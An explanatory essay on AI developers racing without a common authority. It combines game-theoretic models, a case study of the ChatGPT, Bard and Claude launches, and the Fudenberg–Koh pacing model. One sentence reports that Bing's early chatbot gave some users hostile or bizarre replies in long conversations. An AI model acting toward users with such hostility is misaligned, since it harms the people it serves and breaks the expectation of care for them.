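# Why AI developers race when no authority governs them all

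## What racing is and four explanations of it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), systems that can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. Several governments treat the outcome as a matter of national strength. Some company leaders also say publicly that the world may not be ready for what they are building. The drive to compete and this concern can exist in the same firm. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has urged caution about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to reach AGI first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research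 organisation RAND, cites both men.

A common explanation for the gap between AI developers' warnings and their conduct is that no authority governs them all, so a developer who slowed down alone would give the lead to someone less careful. That may be right, but the same behaviour could also result from the rewards of being first, rivals' ignorance of one another, or badly designed companies and pledges.

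In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics" among AI developers or states scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The panel put the chance that such competition would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 16.6% (95% interval 12.0 to 21.6), assuming that nobody adds new safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster could qualify. Saeri and colleagues describe such figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

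### Racing and ordinary competition

Racing means developing or deploying AI faster, or with less care, than a developer would choose if its rivals had to keep to the same pace. A company that ships early because customers are waiting, or because its managers think the product is safe, may be competing fiercely, but it isn't racing, because it would ship early even if its rivals were held to the same pace. In 1955 Harlow Curtice, then president of General Motors, told a US Senate committee that his company would lose its position if it relaxed for a moment. He was describing ordinary competition. It would have been racing only if he had also wanted every carmaker to relax together.

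Ordinary competition can hurt all the competitors and still do good. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a price war, which every seller would like to end but which mostly benefits buyers. AI competition differs to the extent that it involves shared risk, meaning harm that one developer's speed imposes on others and that the developer therefore only partly takes into account.

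They describe several companies working on similar systems, each of which values first place above second and second above third. If one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its expected rank rises and everyone else's falls, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Once they all have, their order is much the same as before, but their systems are riskier. In the extreme case, the winner barely gains from winning.

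All of this assumes a prize, the part of the reward that goes to whoever is ahead, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be small. Latecomers can borrow from the leader's research and enter the market when its rules are clearer, and some scholars argue that they often do better than pioneers. A race may also have no finish line, with companies trying to stay ahead of one another indefinitely. In that case, a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

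The definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe the pace a developer would have chosen if its rivals had been under the same limit. Developers can tell us, but a chief executive who promises to slow down if everyone else does gets credit for prudence without having to change the schedule. Conduct is better evidence, especially when we can compare it before and after a change in the developer's situation.

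### Companies under a state, and states under nobody

The phrase "no governing authority" covers two rather different situations. Companies within one country do have a common authority that can set and enforce rules for all of them. If American developers race one another, they do so under a government that could bind them but mostly has not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. In the domestic case, we need to explain why a government with the power to make a rule has not made it.

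States have no authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. The term does not imply disorder. For example, no court can compel both the United States and China to honour an agreement about AI.

The two situations overlap. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so if one country regulates alone, governments may compete to offer the friendliest rules. A legislature may also hold back from regulating because it fears competition from foreign developers. Still, persuading a government to use a power it has is a different problem from creating a power that exists nowhere.

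### Missing authority as a permissive cause

The missing-authority explanation has a long history in the study of war. Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959) traced the recurrence of war to anarchy. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) quotes him as writing that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it."

Waltz distinguished permissive causes, which let an outcome happen, from what he called "efficient" causes, which bring it about. He treated the absence of a governing authority as a permissive cause, and used bank robbery as an example. If the police grow weaker, robberies will increase, but the robbers still need a desire for money and a certain boldness, and some people won't rob banks however weak the police become.

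For AI, this means that the lack of an authority could explain why racing is possible and why it keeps returning. It could hardly explain why one company rushed out a product while another waited, since the authority was missing for both. A modest reading of the claim is that nothing stops developers from racing, and something else makes them want to. A strong reading is that the lack of an authority is enough by itself to cause racing. Pacing means deliberately holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match. If rivals manage it without anyone to compel them, that counts against the strong reading but not the modest one.

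### Payoffs: two games with no authority in them

Payoffs are what each competitor gains or loses under each combination of choices, including the losses from an accident. Abraham and colleagues use a very small model to show how much depends on them. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk mitigation. One will build AGI first and receive a reward A, and the other will receive a smaller reward B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the disasters that haste makes more likely.

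The arithmetic works for developers as well as countries, so the players here are two developers, who each either pace or race. The example uses invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B, one quarter for x, and 1 for the shared cost. Each cell gives Developer 1's expected payoff and then Developer 2's.

| Shared cost of 1 | Developer 2 paces | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 paces** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
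| **Developer 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If two developers both pace, each has an even chance of getting 10 for finishing first or 2 for finishing second, so each can expect 6 on average. If only one races, it finishes first three times in four, which gives it an average of 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for racing.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. If Developer 2 paces, Developer 1 does better by racing, because it gets 7 instead of 6. If Developer 2 races, Developer 1 still does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 3. The same is true for Developer 2, so both race and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by pacing. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone.

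Now raise the shared cost from 1 to 3 and leave everything else as it was.

| Shared cost of 3 | Developer 2 paces | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 paces** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Developer 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hungry men who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare. If Developer 2 paces, Developer 1 now does best by pacing too, since 6 is more than 5. If Developer 2 races, Developer 1 should still race, since 3 is more than 1. Mutual pacing is now an equilibrium, and both developers prefer it, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium too.

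Neither table contains an authority. Yet only when the shared cost is 1 is racing each side's best choice whatever the other does. In the general form that Abraham and colleagues derive, this happens when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the extra chance of winning that a developer gains by rushing, multiplied by the gap between first and second place. With the numbers above, it equals 2, which is between 1 and 3.

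An authority would affect the race by changing the payoffs. Suppose a regulator fines any racer 3 when the shared cost is 1. The lone racer's payoff drops from 7 to 4 and the payoff for mutual racing drops from 5 to 2, so pacing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The payoffs can also change without a regulator. If second place were worth 8 instead of 2, the gain from haste would fall to 0.5, which is below even the lower shared cost, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

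This model is too simple to rely on heavily. It assumes that haste always adds danger, that one hasty developer is as dangerous to the world as two, and that the developers choose only once. If a prisoner's dilemma repeats with no known end, the threat of later retaliation can sustain restraint, but that threat may be less effective if one breakthrough ends the game.

### Fear, secrecy and broken promises

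In a stag hunt, everyone wants the same result but may still fail to get it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that one hunter may suspect that another will leave to chase a passing rabbit, or that the other distrusts a third. If he voices this suspicion, the others have more reason to expect him to desert, and so more reason to desert themselves.

States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended. Similarly, an AI developer might build a stronger system only to avoid falling behind a careless rival, and so convince the rival that it must hurry.

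How severe the dilemma is depends on how much a side loses if it alone holds back. Jervis recalls the American dispute over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought such a lead meant almost certain catastrophe. In the tables, their disagreement is about the payoff to the side that paces while the other races.

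People can also overlook a possible outcome. A 1903 British army memorandum on a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan discussed what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It favoured building. Jervis observes that it never mentioned the case where neither built. This was loosely an information problem, which means not knowing, or misjudging, a rival's progress, intentions or compliance.

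Fearon asks the harder question of why two rational governments would go to war. War is costly, so they should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The fact that nobody forbids them to fight does not explain why they miss that bargain, but Fearon finds two good explanations.

One is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Leaders know more than their opponents about their own strength and resolve, and they can get better terms by bluffing, so their opponents can't learn the truth just by asking. A developer negotiating a joint slowdown might have similar reasons to exaggerate its lead or its readiness to walk away.

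Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a party can't make a believable promise because it would gain by breaking it later. In the table with a shared cost of 1, a developer whose rival believes its promise to pace gets 7 by breaking the promise and only 6 by keeping it. The rival can see this in the same table, so it has reason to doubt the promise. With a shared cost of 3, the developer would do better to keep its promise, and the only difficulty would be convincing the rival that both sides see the numbers that way.

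The commitment problem overlaps with the explanation from authority, because a court that could enforce the promise would solve the problem. Fearon accepts this, but he objects to writers who cite anarchy without explaining how it prevents a bargain. He was writing about war, however, and he grants that anarchy and the security dilemma "may well foster arms races". Competition between AI developers looks more like an arms race than a war, so his objection has less force here.

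Verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping to an agreement, is relevant to both of Fearon's answers. Abraham and colleagues point out that in every version of their game a country will accelerate if it believes its rival will, so a credible sign of restraint is useful even in a stag hunt. In a repeated game, the parties must also detect a breach before they can punish it, though detection doesn't ensure that they will.

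### How companies, pledges and rules are built

Institutional design is how people build companies, pledges, reward systems and regulators, as distinct from whether a common authority exists. It belongs on the list because states do cooperate without a world government. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) makes the best-known case for this. It argues that international institutions rarely command anyone, but they give governments information about one another, settle what counts as a breach, and make deals easier to reach. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) likewise stresses the ability to tell cooperation from defection, and considers ways to lengthen the "shadow of the future", the weight that later dealings carry in a present decision.

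Askell and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI companies. They list five conditions, none of them a governing authority, that make it easier for rivals to cooperate on developing AI responsibly: trust, large gains if all cooperate, small losses for a company that shows restraint when its rivals don't, small gains for one that exploits the others' restraint, and large losses if everyone defects. Trust concerns what rivals expect of one another. The other four are entries in the tables above. Jervis gave nearly the same list of conditions for states in 1978.

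Design adds ways to bring such conditions about. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. The same signatories, competing for the same prize, might therefore keep a pledge with published tests and an outside examiner but break a vague one.

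Design is treated as a separate cause mainly because it can vary by itself. Two companies in the same market, under the same government, may answer to boards that are set up very differently. Sceptics could still object that design is not a separate cause, since a good pledge, when it works, does so by changing payoffs or information, and this objection has some merit.

### Telling the explanations apart

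Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market quickly, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. This is plausible, but defenders of almost any explanation of racing could cite it, because regulation needs an authority, liability changes payoffs, buyers punish only the failures they learn about, and self-regulation relies on codes the industry designs itself. When two industries differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

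The causes can also combine. A developer may want a large prize, misread its rivals, answer to a weak board and face no binding rule. Removing one of these causes may slow its racing without ending it, since, as Waltz warned, an effect with several causes can persist after any one of them is removed. The useful cases for testing the explanations are therefore those in which one suspected cause varies while the others stay roughly constant. The predictions below consider each explanation separately and assume the other causes stay constant.

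| Explanation | What should change racing | What should leave it unchanged | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common authority | A body gains, loses or begins to use the power to bind every rival | New pledges, better information or a smaller prize, while nobody can enforce a limit | Rivals pace with no such body over them (against the strong reading); rivals race in defiance of one that enforces limits (against both readings) |
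| Payoffs | The prize shrinks or grows; a developer bears more or less of the harm from its own accidents | A new authority or pledge that alters nobody's gains and losses | Racing stays the same after a large change in the prize or in who bears the harm |
| Information and commitment | Rivals gain or lose the means to check one another, or to make promises that it pays to keep | Promises that nobody can check and that would pay to break | Rivals who can see one another's work and trust one another's promises race anyway |
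| Institutional design | A company changes who can halt a release; a pledge gains or loses clear tests and outside examiners | A new authority that leaves companies, pledges and rewards as they were | Differently built companies and pledges give way alike under the same pressure |

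## ChatGPT and the rivals' replies, 2022 to 2023

In early December 2022, Google's executives explained to their staff why the company was holding back a chatbot. Two months later, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a sensation, they announced one. No American agency had to approve chatbots at either time, so a change in the rules can't explain why Google sped up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made their own choices about similar technology in the same period, under the same government, and not all of them chose to move quickly.

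### Microsoft's fear of falling behind

The worry about rivals predated ChatGPT. On 12 June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. Their exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public in heavily redacted form through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google.

Scott admitted he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and Google's two AI labs while they seemed to be competing over game-playing systems. He changed his mind when he looked at how they trained language models. Microsoft had tried to reproduce the large version of BERT, a Google model for interpreting text. This took about six months, even with Google's design to copy, because Microsoft's computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started,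 so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott could see the results in Google Search, which had just improved by 10 percentage points on a measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked. He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella copied in the chief financial officer and replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this." The redactions leave it unclear what "this" was, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and at least $10 billion more later, as Confino (2024) recounts in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*.

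So a belief about rivals probably contributed to a large investment more than three years before chatbots had a mass market. It is harder to call this racing, because nothing legible in the exchange concerns safety or suggests that Scott would have preferred a slower pace for everyone. He was comparing equipment and products, as an executive in any industry might.

### Two companies that held back

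Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), before ChatGPT existed. At the December 2022 staff meeting, a popular question was whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, answered that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust what Google tells them. Newsio (2022) carried this account from the broadcaster CNBC. Pichai and Dean also spoke of "reputational risk" and the need to move "conservatively", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

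Google's executives worried that the system would give answers that sounded right but were wrong. Such answers would hurt users too, but the executives stressed the harm to Google and pointed out that small start-ups had less to lose, in remarks that Gizmodo summarised. Google had another reason to wait, which Pichai and Dean don't seem to have mentioned. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for the advertisements that appear beside search results, so Google's own product could have hurt its main business, as Android Authority noted at the time. Both reasons for caution were commercial, and a stronger commercial reason for speed could outweigh them.

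Anthropic, a start-up of about 50 people founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, also had a working chatbot. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the first training of Claude to spring 2022. The company explained there that it had prioritized safety research over public release, and that it generally didn't publish work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since put more emphasis on how rivals would react, saying in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile. "But it's not totally clear-cut." In a 2026 interview he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

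The later explanation is consistent with the earlier one, but it calls for some caution because Amodei gave it after a race had visibly begun, when a reputation for restraint was useful to his company. Anthropic's motives are less clear than its actions. For months, it held back a chatbot that it could have released.

### The two weeks before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company rushed the release. In their account, which Inside Retail republished in June 2026, some OpenAI employees had been building a "super-assistant" while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. Officials had considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, the company's next large model. Then, in mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told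 staff to build a chatbot fast. One of the four remembered the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

If this is right, OpenAI brought its launch forward by three months or more because of a rival that had chosen to hold back. This resembles Jervis's stag hunt, in which a hunter deserts because he suspects that others will. Anthropic had not publicly promised to wait. Even if it had, OpenAI might reasonably have wondered how long Anthropic would keep the promise, since it could have released Claude at any time.

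The story warrants caution because the four people are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier. When they spoke, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and their chief executives were openly feuding. Officials had only considered the March launch "at one point".

Named executives have also described hesitating over the release more than rushing it. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that the leadership spent an entire meeting debating whether to release the tool (summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). These accounts are compatible with the rumour, since people who are unsure about a product may be especially likely to release it when they hear news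 of a rival.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. It had a million users within five days. These low guesses don't fit easily with the idea that OpenAI was trying to win an enormous prize.

OpenAI's internal checks seem to have played little part in the launch of ChatGPT. Some employees in safety roles did not notice it. Helen Toner, then a member of the non-profit board that oversaw the company, testified in 2026 that the board learned of the launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. The directors could not have delayed a release they hadn't heard about, whatever their powers. They might not have objected anyway, since even enthusiasts expected little of ChatGPT.

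### Code red, Bing and Bard

Google abandoned its caution within the month. In late December Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that its management had declared a "code red", and that one executive thought the effort would make or break the company's future. Pichai moved teams from other projects onto AI products and called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings. Ars Technica's *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* reports that by January the company was hoping to reveal more than 20 new products and demonstrate a version of its search engine with a chatbot. The article values the search business that Google thought was under threat at $149 billion.

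Some observers thought the danger to Google was uncertain. *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?*, a newsletter essay, described how such models could transform search but also the hurdles they would have to clear first. Brian Nowak, a Morgan Stanley analyst who covered Alphabet, described a persistent fear that language models would displace Google as people's way into the internet, though TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* called this a big "might". Google's executives acted on the fear, which matters more for explaining the company's conduct than whether the fear was sound.

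Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on Monday 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The Conversation reported that Microsoft's shares rose 3% on the news that it would bring ChatGPT into Bing and its office software.

A Google advertisement showed someone asking Bard what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of planets outside our solar system, though a European telescope in Chile had done this years earlier. Reuters pointed out the mistake on Wednesday 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and closed 7.68% lower (The National, 2023), which took about $100 billion off the company's market value. At the time, only specialist testers could use Bard.

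The wrong answer from Google's chatbot may not have been the only reason Alphabet's shares fell, though headlines presented it that way. The East African's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023) also blamed a company event that same day, which failed to impress investors and fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Investors may therefore have been punishing Google for carelessness, for delay, or for both, and we can't tell from one day's share price how much each contributed.

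Google opened Bard to the public anyway, in the United States and Britain in March and in the European Union later. Anthropic had been willing to avoid going first, but not to stay out of the market. It released Claude, also in March, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

### What changed that winter

AI developers had no common authority over them throughout this period, so that alone cannot explain why Google was cautious in early December and in a hurry by the end of the month. At most, it was what Waltz would call a permissive cause. Something else must have changed, and there are three good candidates.

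One reason rivals responded to ChatGPT was that its launch showed the size of the market. The technology had existed for some time, but nobody had known how many people wanted to talk to it. Fortune compared the launch to that of the iPod, which came after other digital music players but set off the boom. When a million people signed up in five days, every company with a similar system had reason to think its own was worth more.

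Google's search revenue is another. Suppose that releasing a chatbot would bring Google new revenue m, but would cost it r in expected damage to its reputation and k in advertising lost from its own search pages. While no rival has a popular chatbot, Google gains by releasing only if

m > r + k.

Once a rival has one, staying out has a cost as well. Call this s, the search business that Google would lose by waiting but keep by replying. Google now gains by releasing if

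m + s > r + k.

ChatGPT raised m by revealing the demand, and it introduced s. It did little to reduce r, as the Bard advertisement soon showed. Pichai and Dean could therefore have been right in December about the damage mistakes could do and still have had good reason to risk it in February.

The last possible explanation is beliefs about rivals, and here OpenAI differed greatly from Google. OpenAI had no search business to defend, and its employees did not foresee the market. If Reuters' sources are right, it hurried because of a rumour about Anthropic. OpenAI would then have moved first largely because of uncertain information about a rival, whereas Google responded largely because of the payoffs it faced.

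The same pattern appeared in December 2025, but this time OpenAI was alarmed at falling behind Google. Goldman (2025) reported that Altman sent his staff a "code red" memo about Google's latest model, Gemini 3, and promised a new model within a week.

The launch of ChatGPT revealed customer demand and threatened Google at the same moment, so the timing alone can't show whether Google was racing. If demand was enough to make Google speed up, even with its rivals under a limit, this was ordinary competition, but if the threat was also needed, Google was racing. Google's "code red" suggests that the threat mattered, since companies don't usually treat demand for something they have already built as an emergency. But a company with a dominant search engine had reasons other than prudence to welcome a delay to everyone's chatbots, so the haste doesn't show that Google gave up a pace it had chosen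 for the public's sake.

### Whether an authority could have prevented it

Defenders of the missing-authority explanation can fairly reply that explaining why the rush began in November 2022 doesn't explain why it was possible. Had an agency required independent tests before any chatbot's release, OpenAI could hardly have shipped one in two weeks, and Google and Anthropic would have risked less by waiting. Amodei compares his decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that don't. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Perrigo that voluntary safety policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that it was now up to governments to supply the rules.

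I think this is right about what an authority could have done, but it is less clear what one would have done. To stop ChatGPT, a regulator in 2022 would have had to consider it more important than OpenAI did, and Altman was calling it "an early demo". A general testing requirement might have delayed the launch by some months, but a regulator who judged each product by its expected importance might well have allowed it.

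It is also not obvious that the game was a prisoner's dilemma. Perrigo estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But the company caught up with OpenAI in about three years, Reuters reported, and in June 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public a week before OpenAI did. By the calculations of Abraham and colleagues, developers have less reason to rush when second place is worth more. Anthropic could not have known in 2022 that it would catch up, and it held Claude back for months rather than years.

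### Whether the haste did much harm

Some would say that these events need no special explanation. Companies saw that people wanted a product and hurried to supply it. Google had been keeping a useful tool from the public, partly to protect its reputation, and competition ended that. The immediate damage was modest. Bard made a mistake about a telescope. Bing's chatbot gave some early users hostile or bizarre replies in long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting their length. The launch of ChatGPT may even have helped safety, since Perrigo credits it with alerting regulators to risks that Amodei had worried about for years.

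This seems to me the better reading for the chatbots of early 2023 alone. But Amodei said he feared what a release would set off, and the objection is weaker there, because ChatGPT did bring a surge of investment and the companies kept reacting to one another. According to Reuters, Amodei moved researchers onto "reasoning" models in late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, and OpenAI put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic released a powerful update to its own in late 2025. Any serious harm from that competition would come from later, more capable systems, so the mildness of the first mistakes is weak evidence of how large the shared risk was.

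## A model of two firms with no regulator

A mathematical model can change one factor while holding the others fixed, unlike the launch of ChatGPT, which changed several at once. In September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier AI development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built such a model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without a government forcing them to. The answer depends mostly on how dangerous it is to rush, but in a middle range of danger it depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

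### How the model works

Two firms develop the same technology. At every moment, each chooses a speed from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can restart at any time.

Safety, which represents things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while neither firm's capability exceeds the safety level. Once the more capable firm passes that level, a disaster can happen. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, either stays constant or rises with the firm's distance above the safety level. At a rate of 0.9, for example, the chance of disaster in the next tenth of a time unit is about 9%. A disaster permanently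 ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate, β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. Firms discount later profits at rate r.

In this model, a firm races when it advances at speed 1. Two firms pace when both advance at speed g, staying exactly level with safety. Each firm can always see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for equilibria in which each firm's plan depends only on the current capabilities and safety level, and is the best reply to the other firm's plan in every possible situation.

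### Three levels of danger

The example below sets α at 2, β at 1, r at 3 and g at 0.5, as Fudenberg and Koh do in one of their illustrations, and keeps the hazard constant above the safety level. Both firms start at the safety level. The values are calculated from the paper's formulas, per unit of starting profit.

A steadily growing stream of profit is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate + hazard rate). With a discount rate of 3, if both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 with no hazard, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40. If both race, their profits grow at 1 but face the hazard, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + hazard rate), or 1/(2 + hazard rate).

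| Hazard above safety | Both pace forever | Both race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Permanent pacing cannot hold |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Pacing and racing are both equilibria |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing is an equilibrium; a plan always to race is not |

Racing together instead of pacing together adds 0.5 to each firm's growth rate. When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms therefore prefer to race. In general this cutoff is

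(1 − g)(α − β).

Below it, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races forever gets at least the racing value, whatever its rival does. Threats of retaliation don't help, since the worst the rival can do is race too.

For firms in this position, full speed is ordinary competition because both want it. A government that wanted them to slow down would have to overrule that shared preference. It might have good reason to, because the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, while the public could lose far more in a real one. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of those wider losses as their own.

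The other cutoff comes from the case of a leading firm whose rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows from full speed to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is 1.0 in the example, but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. When the hazard is above 1.0, slowing is worthwhile, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

The gap between the cutoffs, where firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants, is (1 − g)β. It exists only because the firms take profit from each other. If a rival's progress did a firm no harm, β would be zero and the gap would vanish.

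### Why one firm cannot end the race by slowing down

Suppose the hazard is 0.9. If both firms slow down, each gives up 0.5 of growth to avoid a hazard of 0.9, so each is better off. If only one slows down, it gives up 1.0 of growth to avoid the same hazard, so it is worse off than if it had not slowed. The extra 0.5 is the harm that its rival's continued progress does to its profits.

A firm acting alone can achieve even less than that, because the risk depends only on whichever firm is ahead. If the two are level and one slows down, the risk still rises as the other advances, so the slower firm loses profit without gaining any safety.

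A firm with a lead can gain a little safety by slowing down, but only for a while. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the firm races at once, it gets 0.3448 per unit of starting profit. If it paces until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the firm gets 0.3396. But if the rival paces from then on, the firm gets about 0.37, by the paper's formula. The firm should therefore slow down if it expects its rival to do the same, but not otherwise.

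This is much like the stag hunt. The race can continue even if neither firm is greedier or more reckless than the other, and it can end without a change in the law. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the firms will reach. A regulator could help just by giving each firm a reason to expect restraint from the other, as could anything else with that effect.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. If both men meant it and cared only about profit, as the model's firms do, they must have thought the hazard was above the lower cutoff, because below it they would have wanted everyone to continue.

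Pacing also depends on where the firms start. Two level firms that have already passed the safety threshold must pause until safety catches up, and they face the hazard while they wait. In the example, at a hazard of 0.9, waiting is worth more to them than racing on only if they are within a calculated limit of about 0.06 units past the threshold. Firms at full speed cover that distance in about an eighth of a time unit. Raising the hazard to 1.2 extends the limit only to about 0.09. So even firms willing to pace may be unwilling to return to a safe position once they have left it, which seems to me the most worrying result in the model.

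Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. Permanent pacing would then be possible at a hazard of 0.3, which was too low before.

### Capabilities hidden until deployment

In the model so far, a firm that breaks from pacing gains no advantage from surprise, because its rival sees the change at once and can match it. But real AI companies use and test models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals cannot see the capability, and it brings neither profit nor risk.

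The firms can try to sustain pacing with a threat. Each paces until it sees its rival breach, then races forever. A firm that cheats therefore races for a period of length L while its rival still paces. By the time the rival responds, the cheater has a capability lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close while the cheater keeps racing.

At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately and almost 0.42 if the rival takes very long to notice. Pacing is worth 0.40. The paper's formula implies that the two are equal at a lag of about 0.61 time units, and the threat deters cheating only if the lag is shorter than that. This maximum lag falls to about 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8, 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.09 at 0.6. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing can survive any lag.

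In this example, secrecy can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. With a lag of 1 and a hazard of 0.9, both firms would still prefer pacing together to racing together, but each would do even better by cheating. These numbers can't be converted into months, because the time unit has no fixed length and the example isn't fitted to any company's accounts.

Secrecy also weakens the result for high hazards. With any lag, racing by both firms is an equilibrium at every level of hazard. This is a weaker kind of equilibrium, because it doesn't require a firm's plan to make sense in situations that never arise.

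Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an outside evaluator who works inside the company, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The evaluator would have no power to stop anyone, but would help by shortening the time in which a firm could cheat unseen.

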